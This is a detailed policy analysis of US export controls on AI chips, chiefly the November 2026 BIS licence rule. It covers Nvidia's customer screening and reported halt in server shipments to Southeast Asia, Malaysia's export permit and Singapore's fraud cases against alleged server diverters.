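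Officials could not slow most shipments to Malaysia or Singapore in the same way, because ordinary local buyers needed no licence. They would have had to write a new rule, send letters to individual suppliers or ask suppliers to help voluntarily. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was planning a rule to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), Free Malaysia Today's publication of the story, describes years of debate among officials about which countries should be able to import American AI chips, and on what terms.

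In March 2026, after prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with smuggling, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Their letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), was addressed to the department, not to suppliers. Suspending licences would not have stopped sales to Malaysian-owned intermediaries that did not need them.

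In November 2024, the US ordered TSMC to stop supplying all advanced AI chips designed by Chinese technology companies, after one of TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei processor, according to Asia Financial. The order covered Chinese chip designers rather than a whole third country.

There is little direct evidence that officials asked suppliers to delay shipments to a region. No report from before November 2026 appears to describe such a request. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia halted shipments there later that month, but a new licence rule was already in force by then.

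### Other reasons to hold back sales

A supplier may have several reasons of its own to stop selling to a customer, so the decision doesn't prove that the government told it to stop, even when officials are known to be worried about that kind of customer.

Fear of prosecution is the most obvious other explanation for Nvidia's cut to its list of authorized customers. In the months before the Financial Times report, US authorities had arrested a Supermicro co-founder, and Taiwanese authorities had raided the offices of Supermicro and two of its supply-chain partners. Singapore had seized a $42 million mansion linked to alleged smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* describes all three. After the Taiwanese operation began, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "We insist our partners are compliant." Nvidia might well have reviewed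 its customers without being asked by Washington. Prosecutions are also a form of government pressure, so the Financial Times's phrase could cover them even if no official asked for a list.

Suppliers may also check customers more closely when chips are scarce. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to know each neocloud's customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Faisal says export controls are behind the tighter checks, and customer names would help Nvidia find hidden Chinese users. But taking chips back from a late project does little to prevent diversion, and makes more sense as a way to stop scarce chips from sitting in a warehouse while other customers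 wait.

Scarcity can also make it cheaper for a supplier to comply with a request. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little by refusing a doubtful neocloud in Johor and supplying a well-known company in Texas instead. Short supply may therefore make government pressure more effective, and a fall in shipments to Malaysia would not show how much each contributed.

A supplier may also act out of commercial caution, because it expects a rule and wants its customers to be ready. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Renting chips to Chinese companies was still mostly legal then, but BIS filed its rule on remote access less than two weeks later. Nvidia may have heard that the rule was coming or guessed it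 from months of public argument.

The 51 per cent threshold was lenient compared with the guidance BIS had already published in May 2025. A provider with 49 per cent of its revenue from China would have passed Nvidia's test but raised a red flag under the guidance, because it could not affirm that none of its users had headquarters in China. The threshold looks more like Nvidia's attempt to reduce its risk and keep its customers than an instruction from BIS, although officials may have known about it and been content with it.

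The 2024 spot checks are easier to connect to a request, because The Information's source said the department asked Nvidia, which then asked the server makers. The choice of countries and the interviews with end users show that diversion was a main concern behind the list of approved buyers, but they don't show whether Nvidia was responding to a request or trying to stay out of court.

On 2 December 2026, Fortune reported that a Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Members of both parties wanted evidence of any government contact with Nvidia about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from both parties about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia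 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A letter warning Nvidia about a particular customer would weaken Huang's defence that the company did not know about the diversion, and would be much better evidence of informal pressure than another unnamed source.

### The argument over informal pressure

Officials have seldom made a general public case for using requests instead of rules. Matthew Axelrod and Alan Estevez, both Biden administration officials, came closest when they defended BIS's private warnings about Russia. Estevez said that companies named on a public list would just change their names. The same reasoning applies to AI chips, since a smuggler who doesn't know that a supplier has been warned has less reason to set up a new company.

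However, warnings are hard to keep secret once suppliers start acting on them. By the time the 2024 spot checks became public, some customers were already copying serial numbers to prepare for an inspection. A buyer may also guess that a supplier has been warned if it suddenly asks for ownership documents or cancels an order without a convincing reason.

A request can take effect quickly. Bloomberg reported on the planned licence rule for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, but both countries remained outside the licence requirement for ordinary local buyers for another 16 months. In the meantime, Nvidia could visit data centres and refuse orders. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can evidently act fast once the administration has decided, so informal pressure has the greatest advantage while officials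 still disagree.

Relying on suppliers' checks can also avoid a diplomatic quarrel. A licence rule must list the countries it covers, and any of their governments can object, whereas a company's list of approved buyers doesn't single out any country as a risk. Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks in Japan, Singapore and Malaysia, but Japan, a close US ally, was not among the five countries BIS added to its licence requirement in November. Private checks may have been a convenient way to deal with doubtful buyers in Japan, although no official appears to have said so.

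Huang has also argued more generally that the industry can be trusted, telling reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said Nvidia's customers knew that diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying its products, "and so they monitor themselves very carefully". Such self-monitoring is plausible for an established cloud company, which needs access to the next generation of chips, but much less so for a shell company set up to make one large purchase and then disappear.

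Banks and Warren quoted these remarks in their March 2026 letter and argued that BIS could no longer base its licensing decisions on assurances from executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome". They pointed out that Singapore was already investigating possible diversion when Huang made his remarks, and that the press had reported Chinese engineers carrying hard drives to Malaysia. Gioino reported that by December 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

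Supermicro's own checks give the senators' argument some support. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal investigation in 2024 found no evasion of export controls. Two years later, prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro's chief executive says the company was a victim of the scheme. Even if that is right, some of the smugglers that the government was relying on Supermicro to find may have worked for the company.

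Other critics worry about buyers who have done nothing wrong. The Next Web points out that a Malaysian or Singaporean operator might be missing from Nvidia's list because of a shareholder it can't easily explain. The operator can reapply, but Nvidia has not published its criteria, hears appeals against its own decisions, and does not have to give reasons. Buyers that pass may still have to wait longer. Analysts quoted in Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* expected Indian cloud providers to face slower purchases and higher compliance costs, even though India was not among the countries where Nvidia had reportedly tightened its checks.

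The Next Web also argues that Chinese chipmakers will gain the business Nvidia turns away. That could happen eventually, but it was unlikely in mid-2026. A technology executive told the Financial Times that China's domestic suppliers were sold out, according to Tom's Hardware, so they would have had few chips to spare for neoclouds in Malaysia.

When Warren asked BIS in July 2026 for its letters to companies, she also asked what it had told chip factories about a January 2025 rule. The rule made factories presume that advanced chips needed a licence unless they had carried out certain checks. Warren believed that BIS had undermined it by not enforcing the broader AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS had not said clearly whether the underlying licence requirement still applied. In June BIS had published questions and answers under a filename that referred to the factory rule, then changed the filename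 "without notice or explanation", according to her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee released. A factory that received private advice from BIS might know what was required of it when its competitors did not.

A formal licence system would not necessarily solve these problems. The suppliers that applied to sell to the Middle East in 2024 had no clear criteria to go by either, and applications rely heavily on information from the seller. Banks and Warren therefore wanted officials to verify end users in person before reauthorising any licences. They also wanted future applications for sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries to include binding commitments that independent auditors could check. If a buyer broke its commitments, the licence would be revoked automatically.

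## The November 2026 licence rule and the halt in shipments to Southeast Asia

On 19 November 2026, BIS took over part of this screening from suppliers. Its new rule requires a licence for AI chips going to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips going to any overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Several news summaries got the rule's scope or deadlines wrong, so its text is a better starting point for judging whether Nvidia was simply obeying it.

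BIS issued the November 2026 licence rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and lets the public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The text uses "SI semiconductors" to mean AI chips because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

The Commerce Department was planning the November rule before the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned a few days before the rule came out. Bloomberg reported a planned rule for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, and before the November rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said the department was finishing it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the scandal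 probably affected its timing more than its content.

In its press release, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually attribute their rules to other bodies, so the statement suggests that the decision came from above BIS. That would fit with the 16 months in which officials had a plan for Malaysia and Thailand but no rule.

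### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. A supplier now needs a licence to export AI chips to any of them, to re-export chips there from another foreign country, or to transfer chips between companies within one of them. The requirement depends on the destination, so a buyer can't avoid it by ordering only a few servers or by having no Chinese customers.

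The rule has an exemption for American companies. A supplier can ship without a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, the reporting duty falls on the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

Since 2023, a buyer whose ultimate parent is Chinese has needed a licence wherever it is located. Buyers in the five countries now don't need one if their ultimate parent is American. The exemption doesn't cover a Japanese or French cloud company building in Johor, even though its government may be a close US ally. It also gives smugglers a reason to set up front companies with American addresses, so suppliers still have to find out who ultimately owns each buyer.

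The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This addresses the risk that a reseller in Kuala Lumpur will open an office in a country that isn't on the list. BIS also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. A supplier with a large order for a country next to Malaysia can't be sure it will still be able to ship without a licence when the servers are ready.

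The rule formally relaxed the law for much of the rest of the world. BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide licence requirement and went back to the older list of countries, with five additions.

### The control on data centres with Chinese customers

The rule's other main licence requirement applies when a supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China.

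A data centre anywhere, including in Osaka or Dublin, needs a licence for its chips if it serves a large enough Chinese customer. Chips going to data centres in China already needed a licence. BIS wrote the new control for data centres in other countries that rent computing power to customers from China. The one-line summary published with Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mistakenly put the data centres in "arms-embargoed nations".

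According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000, added up over all the chips involved. BIS introduced this measure in 2023. In an analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule, the law firm Perkins Coie equated a total of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. By that ratio, the new threshold is about 760 such chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If each chip had twice the processing performance, half as many would reach the threshold.

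Ninety-five servers is a small installation by the standards of AI companies. At about 10 kilowatts each, they draw roughly a megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which BIS, in its 2025 guidance, asked suppliers to take extra care. But a Chinese start-up that rents 200 chips to adapt an existing model stays well below 95 servers.

An operator can't get under the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company serves a developer in Hangzhou with 500 chips in Singapore and another 500 in Johor, and the sites work as one, the company is over the threshold. It is less clear what happens if the developer rents 500 chips from each of several unrelated operators. The operators might not know about one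 another, and each could truthfully say that it was below the 12,000,000 threshold.

BIS attached the licence requirement to the export, re-export or transfer of the chips. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), an aggregator's digest of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the rule as making remote access an export, which is a fair account of its purpose but not of how it works. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position that providing computing power over a network is outside the EAR, but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

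BIS controls can still apply to chips that arrived years ago. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company after the original export, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country even if nobody moves a server. The operator needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand.

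The control also covers US-origin chips inside foreign products. The EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content is only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, a company can't use this allowance if it knows the chips are going to a prohibited use, so a server assembled in Thailand isn't exempt just because it contains Thai parts.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. It said these don't pose the same threat to national security as training advanced AI models. Chinese internet companies use a lot of computing power for recommendations, so this could be a large exemption. It could also be hard to police, because a Chinese group may own both a shopping app and an AI laboratory, and the operator renting it 2,000 chips has to know which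 of the two is using the chips.

BIS will review applications under the data-centre control case by case, but it still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for its own subsidiary in Malaysia. On paper, a Chinese developer has a better chance of renting from an independent operator there than of owning a data centre.

Nvidia's own test for cloud companies, reported earlier that month, was based on the share of revenue they earned outside China, while BIS measured what it was worried about, how much computing power Chinese companies can use. A giant provider with only 5 per cent of its revenue from China could therefore pass Nvidia's test easily and still need a licence, because that share might involve thousands of chips. A tiny provider with mostly Chinese customers would fail Nvidia's test but might never come near BIS's threshold.

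### Who has 90 days

The rule took effect on the day it was published. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* was more accurate, but stated that cloud providers in general had 90 days to obtain licences.

The 90-day grace period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published. To continue, they have to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. Suppliers don't get 90 more days to ship servers to Malaysia, and the grace period doesn't cover a data centre that takes on its first large Chinese customer in December.

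A data centre must obtain the licence in that time, so just applying by then won't be enough. If BIS is slow to answer, an operator that did everything asked of it could reach 17 February without a licence and have to decide whether to cut off a customer.

BIS says that an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threatens the operator's future supply of chips, much like the Entity List warning in the May 2025 guidance. The wording is odd for a legal deadline, because one would expect BIS to say that the operator had broken the law.

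Doubts about BIS's legal powers may explain the rule's wording. The chips are already in place, so nothing new crosses a border when a customer logs in. *IAPS's Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by a think tank that studies AI policy, warns that US export controls do not clearly cover rented cloud computing. If a court agreed, BIS would still control the operator's next order of chips. So even after the rule, part of the pressure on data centres comes from the possibility that the government will restrict their future chip orders.

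Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. They have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Three invented buyers

Suppose that three companies each want more AI servers in late November 2026.

A cloud company headquartered in Seattle is expanding its data centre in Johor. It orders 300 servers from an American server maker for customers in Malaysia and Australia. Because the buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States, the server maker needs no licence to ship them to Malaysia. It confirms the buyer's ownership, files the required report and ships the servers.

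The server maker does need a licence if it knows that the cloud company plans to rent 1,000 of the new chips to an AI developer in Shanghai. At a score of 16,000 each, the chips total 16 million, which is above the threshold, and BIS's American exemption applies to the five-country requirement but not to the data-centre control. If the cloud company only finds the Shanghai customer a year later, it will need a licence itself before it provides the service.

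The next buyer is a Malaysian-owned company based in Kuala Lumpur that rents computing power to local banks and hospitals and wants ten servers. It has no Chinese customers and would be far below the threshold even if it had some. A supplier could have shipped the servers without a BIS licence on 18 November, but needed one from 19 November.

If the servers were already at sea on 19 November, they may qualify for the 30-day allowance. If they were still in a factory in Taiwan, the company has to wait. It can keep using the servers it already has, but selling any of them to another Malaysian company counts as a transfer within Malaysia and needs a licence too. The 90-day provision does not help the company.

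This company has done nothing to cause concern, but it bears most of the burden of the country requirement. If BIS generally presumes approval for Malaysia, as it said it would for Vietnam and the Gulf states in 2023, the company should eventually get its servers, but months after its American competitor in Johor.

The last company is in Singapore, has local owners, and has rented 2,000 chips to a Chinese AI developer since 2025. At 16,000 each, the chips total 32 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. The company was already providing the service when the rule came out, so it has until 17 February to obtain a licence. It could instead end the contract or cut the developer's share to 700 chips, which would be under the threshold.

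It can't make the arrangement permissible by calling the developer's work a recommender system, unless the chips actually run one. It also can't move the work of 1,300 chips to a second site and count the two sites separately if they are linked.

The Singapore company also wants 20 new servers for a British insurance company. It needs a licence for them because they are going to Singapore, regardless of who will use them. BIS will presumably want to know about the company's Chinese customer before granting one. The company therefore has a strong reason to settle the matter well before February, since a data centre that can't buy new chips will gradually lose its other customers too.

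All three suppliers have to ask about customers as well as buyers. BIS expects "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centres, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Its 2025 guidance recommended something similar. But for most buyers in the five countries, a supplier that is satisfied with the answers now has to send them to BIS and wait for a decision before shipping.

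### The reported halt

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told makers of servers containing its chips to stop deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

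The newspaper said it was unclear whether the halt would last only while Nvidia and its partners worked through the new requirements. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, which were sent outside office hours. Reuters gave no date for Nvidia's instruction.

Other outlets quickly repeated the story with small changes in wording. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Nvidia "instructed" its partners, while Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that it "asked" them. The difference could matter because an instruction would suggest more control over servers that Dell has already built than a request would. But each outlet was retelling the same report, so the choice of verb probably reflects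 editing more than what Nvidia did.

The distinction may not matter much in practice. Dell and Supermicro depend on Nvidia for their next allocation of chips, so they are unlikely to refuse its request. A Malaysian buyer would have seen the same result either way. The table compares what the rule requires with what the press reported.

| Buyer or shipment | November 2026 rule | Reported halt |
|---|---|---|
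| Locally owned company in the four countries | Licence needed | Orders stopped |
| Chinese-owned company in the four countries | Licence needed, as since November 2023 | Orders stopped |
| American-owned company in the four countries | No licence for the destination, but the supplier must report | No exception reported |
| Company in Brazil without an American parent | Licence needed | Brazil not mentioned |
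| Goods already on their way on 19 November | May finish the journey by 21 December, on conditions | Not clear |

Most of the halt looks like ordinary compliance. After 19 November, Dell and Supermicro needed a licence to ship to Malaysian-owned or Singaporean-owned buyers, and a week is very little time to apply for one and get an answer.

Over-compliance is most likely in sales to American-owned data centres. The rule still allows these sales, and the buyers include some of Nvidia's biggest customers. If Nvidia stopped these sales too, it went further than the rule required. A short pause would be understandable, though, because the supplier has to work out which buyers qualify, check their ultimate parents and set up a way to report the shipments. A mistake could be expensive, particularly if BIS takes the view that a seller can be liable without knowing who the real owner was.

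It is also possible that these orders never stopped. The newspaper's sources may have been talking about the smaller companies that buy through Dell and Supermicro, and not thought to mention an American cloud company whose orders were still shipping. A few weeks of shipping data should help settle this. If servers kept arriving at American-owned sites in Johor in late November and December, the "halt" was mostly an effect of the licence requirement.

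The same licence requirement applies to Brazil, so a company that stopped shipments only because of the rule would have had to stop them there too. The newspaper report doesn't mention a halt in Brazil. Perhaps there was one and the three sources knew only about Southeast Asia, or Brazilian orders were too few for anyone to notice. Nvidia may instead have acted first where Washington was most worried about diversion, but the omission isn't enough to show that.

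Nvidia had reasons to look strict. Its board had reinstated Huang on 23 November, three days before the report appeared, and he was due to answer senators' questions on 3 December. Any server that reached a doubtful buyer in that fortnight would have badly damaged the company. Dell and Supermicro had their own legal duty to obtain licences, so Nvidia didn't strictly need to tell them to stop, but doing so made sure that no partner would interpret the rule more loosely.

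None of this shows that an official asked for the halt, and no such request has been reported. The rule alone explains most of it. The halt is therefore weak evidence of informal pressure, much weaker than the 2024 spot checks, when suppliers acted without a new rule requiring it. It does show that a licence requirement works much faster than a request. Nvidia's review of its Asian customers took months, while the rule ended unlicensed sales to non-American buyers in the five countries in a day.

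### The effect on buyers, and other reactions

As of early December, there appear to be no public reports that the halt has ended or that BIS has decided a licence application under the new rule. Without licence decisions, it is hard to tell whether the rule will delay shipments or effectively ban them. If BIS approves most Malaysian-owned buyers within a couple of months, the rule will work as a check on ownership and use. If applications take a year, the Malaysian company in the example may give up and rent from the American one.

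SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure is surprisingly precise for something so recent, and it combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones that may go ahead once a licence arrives. The sum also can't all be counted as prevented diversion, because renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly legal until 19 November.

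Some of the lost business may have little to do with the rule's requirements. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that investors and companies in the supply chain are pulling back from business with any Chinese connection. A lender can refuse to finance any data centre with Chinese customers, without checking how many chips those customers use. An operator below the threshold could then lose its funding even though it needs no licence to serve them.

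SemiAnalysis also thinks that Chinese laboratories may move training to data centres in China and use foreign ones for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). This would make sense under the threshold because training a large model usually needs thousands of chips working closely together, which is what BIS now counts, while inference is much easier to divide among smaller, unconnected sites. The rule could therefore make it harder to train Chinese models abroad but leave much of the rental business unaffected.

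If Chinese laboratories can't get enough chips from domestic makers or under licence to train in China, the rule will also make smuggling more profitable. A developer that legally rented 2,000 chips in Singapore until November has lost its easiest option, and someone will offer to sell it smuggled servers instead. BIS may have replaced a legal trade that it could partly monitor with an illegal one that it can't. It is too soon after the rule to know how many developers will risk buying smuggled servers.

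On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster says that parts of the rule came as a surprise and will have major implications for a broad set of industries. It identifies the 12,000,000 threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centres as key issues for public comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible advice for a client, but it also shows how an operator might arrange its business to stay below the threshold.

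One part of the rule has drawn less attention because it concerns chip factories. If a chip's designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence, BIS now gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that advanced chips need one. The change is meant to stop companies that can't buy Nvidia's AI chips from having their own made abroad.

Congress may settle whether BIS has authority over rented computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would state clearly that BIS can control remote access to restricted chips, so the agency would no longer have to base its authority on the movement or changed use of the hardware. IAPS supports the idea but thinks the Senate's version, S. 3519, defines cloud services too narrowly, and recommends broadening the definition.

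## What governments in Southeast Asia have said and done

The US government has put pressure on other governments as well as on suppliers. Ministers have sometimes described its requests in public, and their statements are better evidence than the unnamed sources behind most reports about Nvidia. But Malaysia and Singapore have no duty to enforce American export law, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur can break US rules without breaking any Malaysian ones. When these two governments have acted, they have used their own permits, customs rules and fraud laws.

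### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country. According to Fortune, he said it wanted to make sure servers went to the right place and didn't "suddenly move to another ship". He had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centres.

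Zafrul was speaking on the record about a request to his own government. Mentioning American pressure may have helped him explain tighter rules to businesses at home, but he had little reason to invent a request that US officials could easily deny.

Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story. The ministry was responding to a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers were bringing data to Malaysia on hard drives to train AI models there. The ministry also offered to help any government that wanted to monitor trade in goods under its own export controls.

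In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips to leave the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The requirement also covers chips that only pass through Malaysia on their way to another country.

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to tell the authorities who their users are. The export permit is therefore aimed at smugglers who bring servers to Malaysia and send them on to China. It does not cover a Chinese group that secretly owns a data centre in Johor, because the servers never leave the country. Zafrul's account suggests that Washington wanted Malaysia to track the chips from arrival, but the permit applies only when they are exported.

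Malaysian customs officers have enforced controls on AI chip shipments at least a few times. On 15 October 2026, they found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million), in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The shipper had declared the servers as electronic components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said they had come from one Asian country and were going to another.

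She suspected the network was behind a similar attempt in June, and said it was linked to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. Customs had called in a Malaysian company that helped with the October shipment. She would not give further details during the investigation.

The permit requirement gave customs a reason to stop the October shipment, which it might not have had two years earlier. However, Aspalila did not name the destination, so the seizure doesn't prove that the servers were going to China. The false declaration also points to a weakness in the rule, since an officer has to open a box declared as "electronic components" to find out that it needed a permit. The five cases together are worth about US$24 million, far less than the transactions Singapore has been investigating.

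### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But it expects companies to take such controls into account and will act if they use fraud to get around them. To prosecute someone for diverting chips, Singapore therefore needs evidence of another offence, such as lying to a supplier or to customs.

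On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They were investigating 22 individuals and companies, and prosecutors charged three men the next day.

K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said on 3 March that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers in the case to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Police suspected that somebody had lied about where the servers would end up. Shanmugam said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he could not confirm this or say whether the servers had left Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

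He also said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off and that the US had made no request. So the case is poor evidence of direct American pressure. But Singapore was under general pressure at the time. In January 2025, US lawmakers had singled it out in a letter urging strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

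Singapore has since brought more charges. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia Group, a set of related Singapore companies, conspired to deceive Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese computer maker Asus. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told the suppliers that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers. The fourth defendant allegedly deceived Supermicro through a separate company. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose companies allegedly acquired servers from Aperia.

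| Defendant | Position | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Conspiring to deceive the three suppliers; money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Conspiring to deceive the three suppliers; money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Conspiring to deceive the three suppliers; money laundering |
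| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Telling Supermicro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out; fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Acquiring 917 servers through the two companies, with reason to believe they were proceeds of Aperia's fraud |

In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors put the value of the transactions in a server fraud case at US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer said he wanted proof of the value of the transactions attributed to his client. The police say about S$38 million from the fraud went towards Wei's purchase of a S$55 million bungalow. They have barred its disposal and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

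If each of the 917 servers held eight high-end AI chips, there were more than 7,300 chips, almost ten times BIS's new threshold for data centres with Chinese customers. However, the police have not published the chip models, and the 41 purchases by Shi's companies may overlap with the transactions that prosecutors described in 2025.

By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison on each fraud charge. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026), the first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July, so the allegations remained untested more than a year after the first arrests.

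Fraud law has a big advantage for prosecutors, who have to show that a buyer lied about who would use the servers but may not have to find the servers, prove that the chips were restricted or show that anyone broke US law. A conviction would therefore not prove that any chips reached China. If Aperia sold the servers to Shi's companies, it was not the end user it claimed to be, but the servers could have gone almost anywhere afterwards.

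The case also depends on the suppliers having asked about the end user. If Dell had sold servers to Aperia without asking, prosecutors would have had no false answer to use. American pressure on suppliers to question their customers can therefore help a country that won't enforce American export law. But the questions do not seem to have stopped the sales. According to the charges, the deception went on for about 15 months and involved three large server makers.

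### Who knows where the servers went

Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". It had asked the US for information from the suppliers, and had asked Malaysia where the servers went next. He argued that every country in the chain would have to enforce its own laws, because none could deal with the problem alone.

In November 2026, Singapore complained publicly about how little help it had received from US authorities and Supermicro. The Ministry of Home Affairs said police had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, since February 2025. Police first learned that the US was interested in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a voluntary check there to verify earlier shipments. Singapore wanted information about Supermicro's sales, but said the company had provided "limited cooperation". It asked US authorities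 for help on 7 July and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September.

US agencies say that their own investigation began in 2024 and that Singapore officials took part in the June check, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because the agencies may have investigated for months before telling Singapore and then worked with its officials on the day of the visit.

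Singapore had its own reasons to publish this account. In February 2026 it had returned the passport of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, after concluding that it lacked evidence to charge her over the company's declarations. Her relationship with Jensen Huang was behind the November scandal at Nvidia, and people asked why Singapore had let her leave. Still, the ministry gave dates and named the American agencies it had asked, so those agencies could challenge the account if it was wrong. The Justice Department may also have had reason to withhold information about Supermicro, since it was building a criminal case against one of the company's co-founders.

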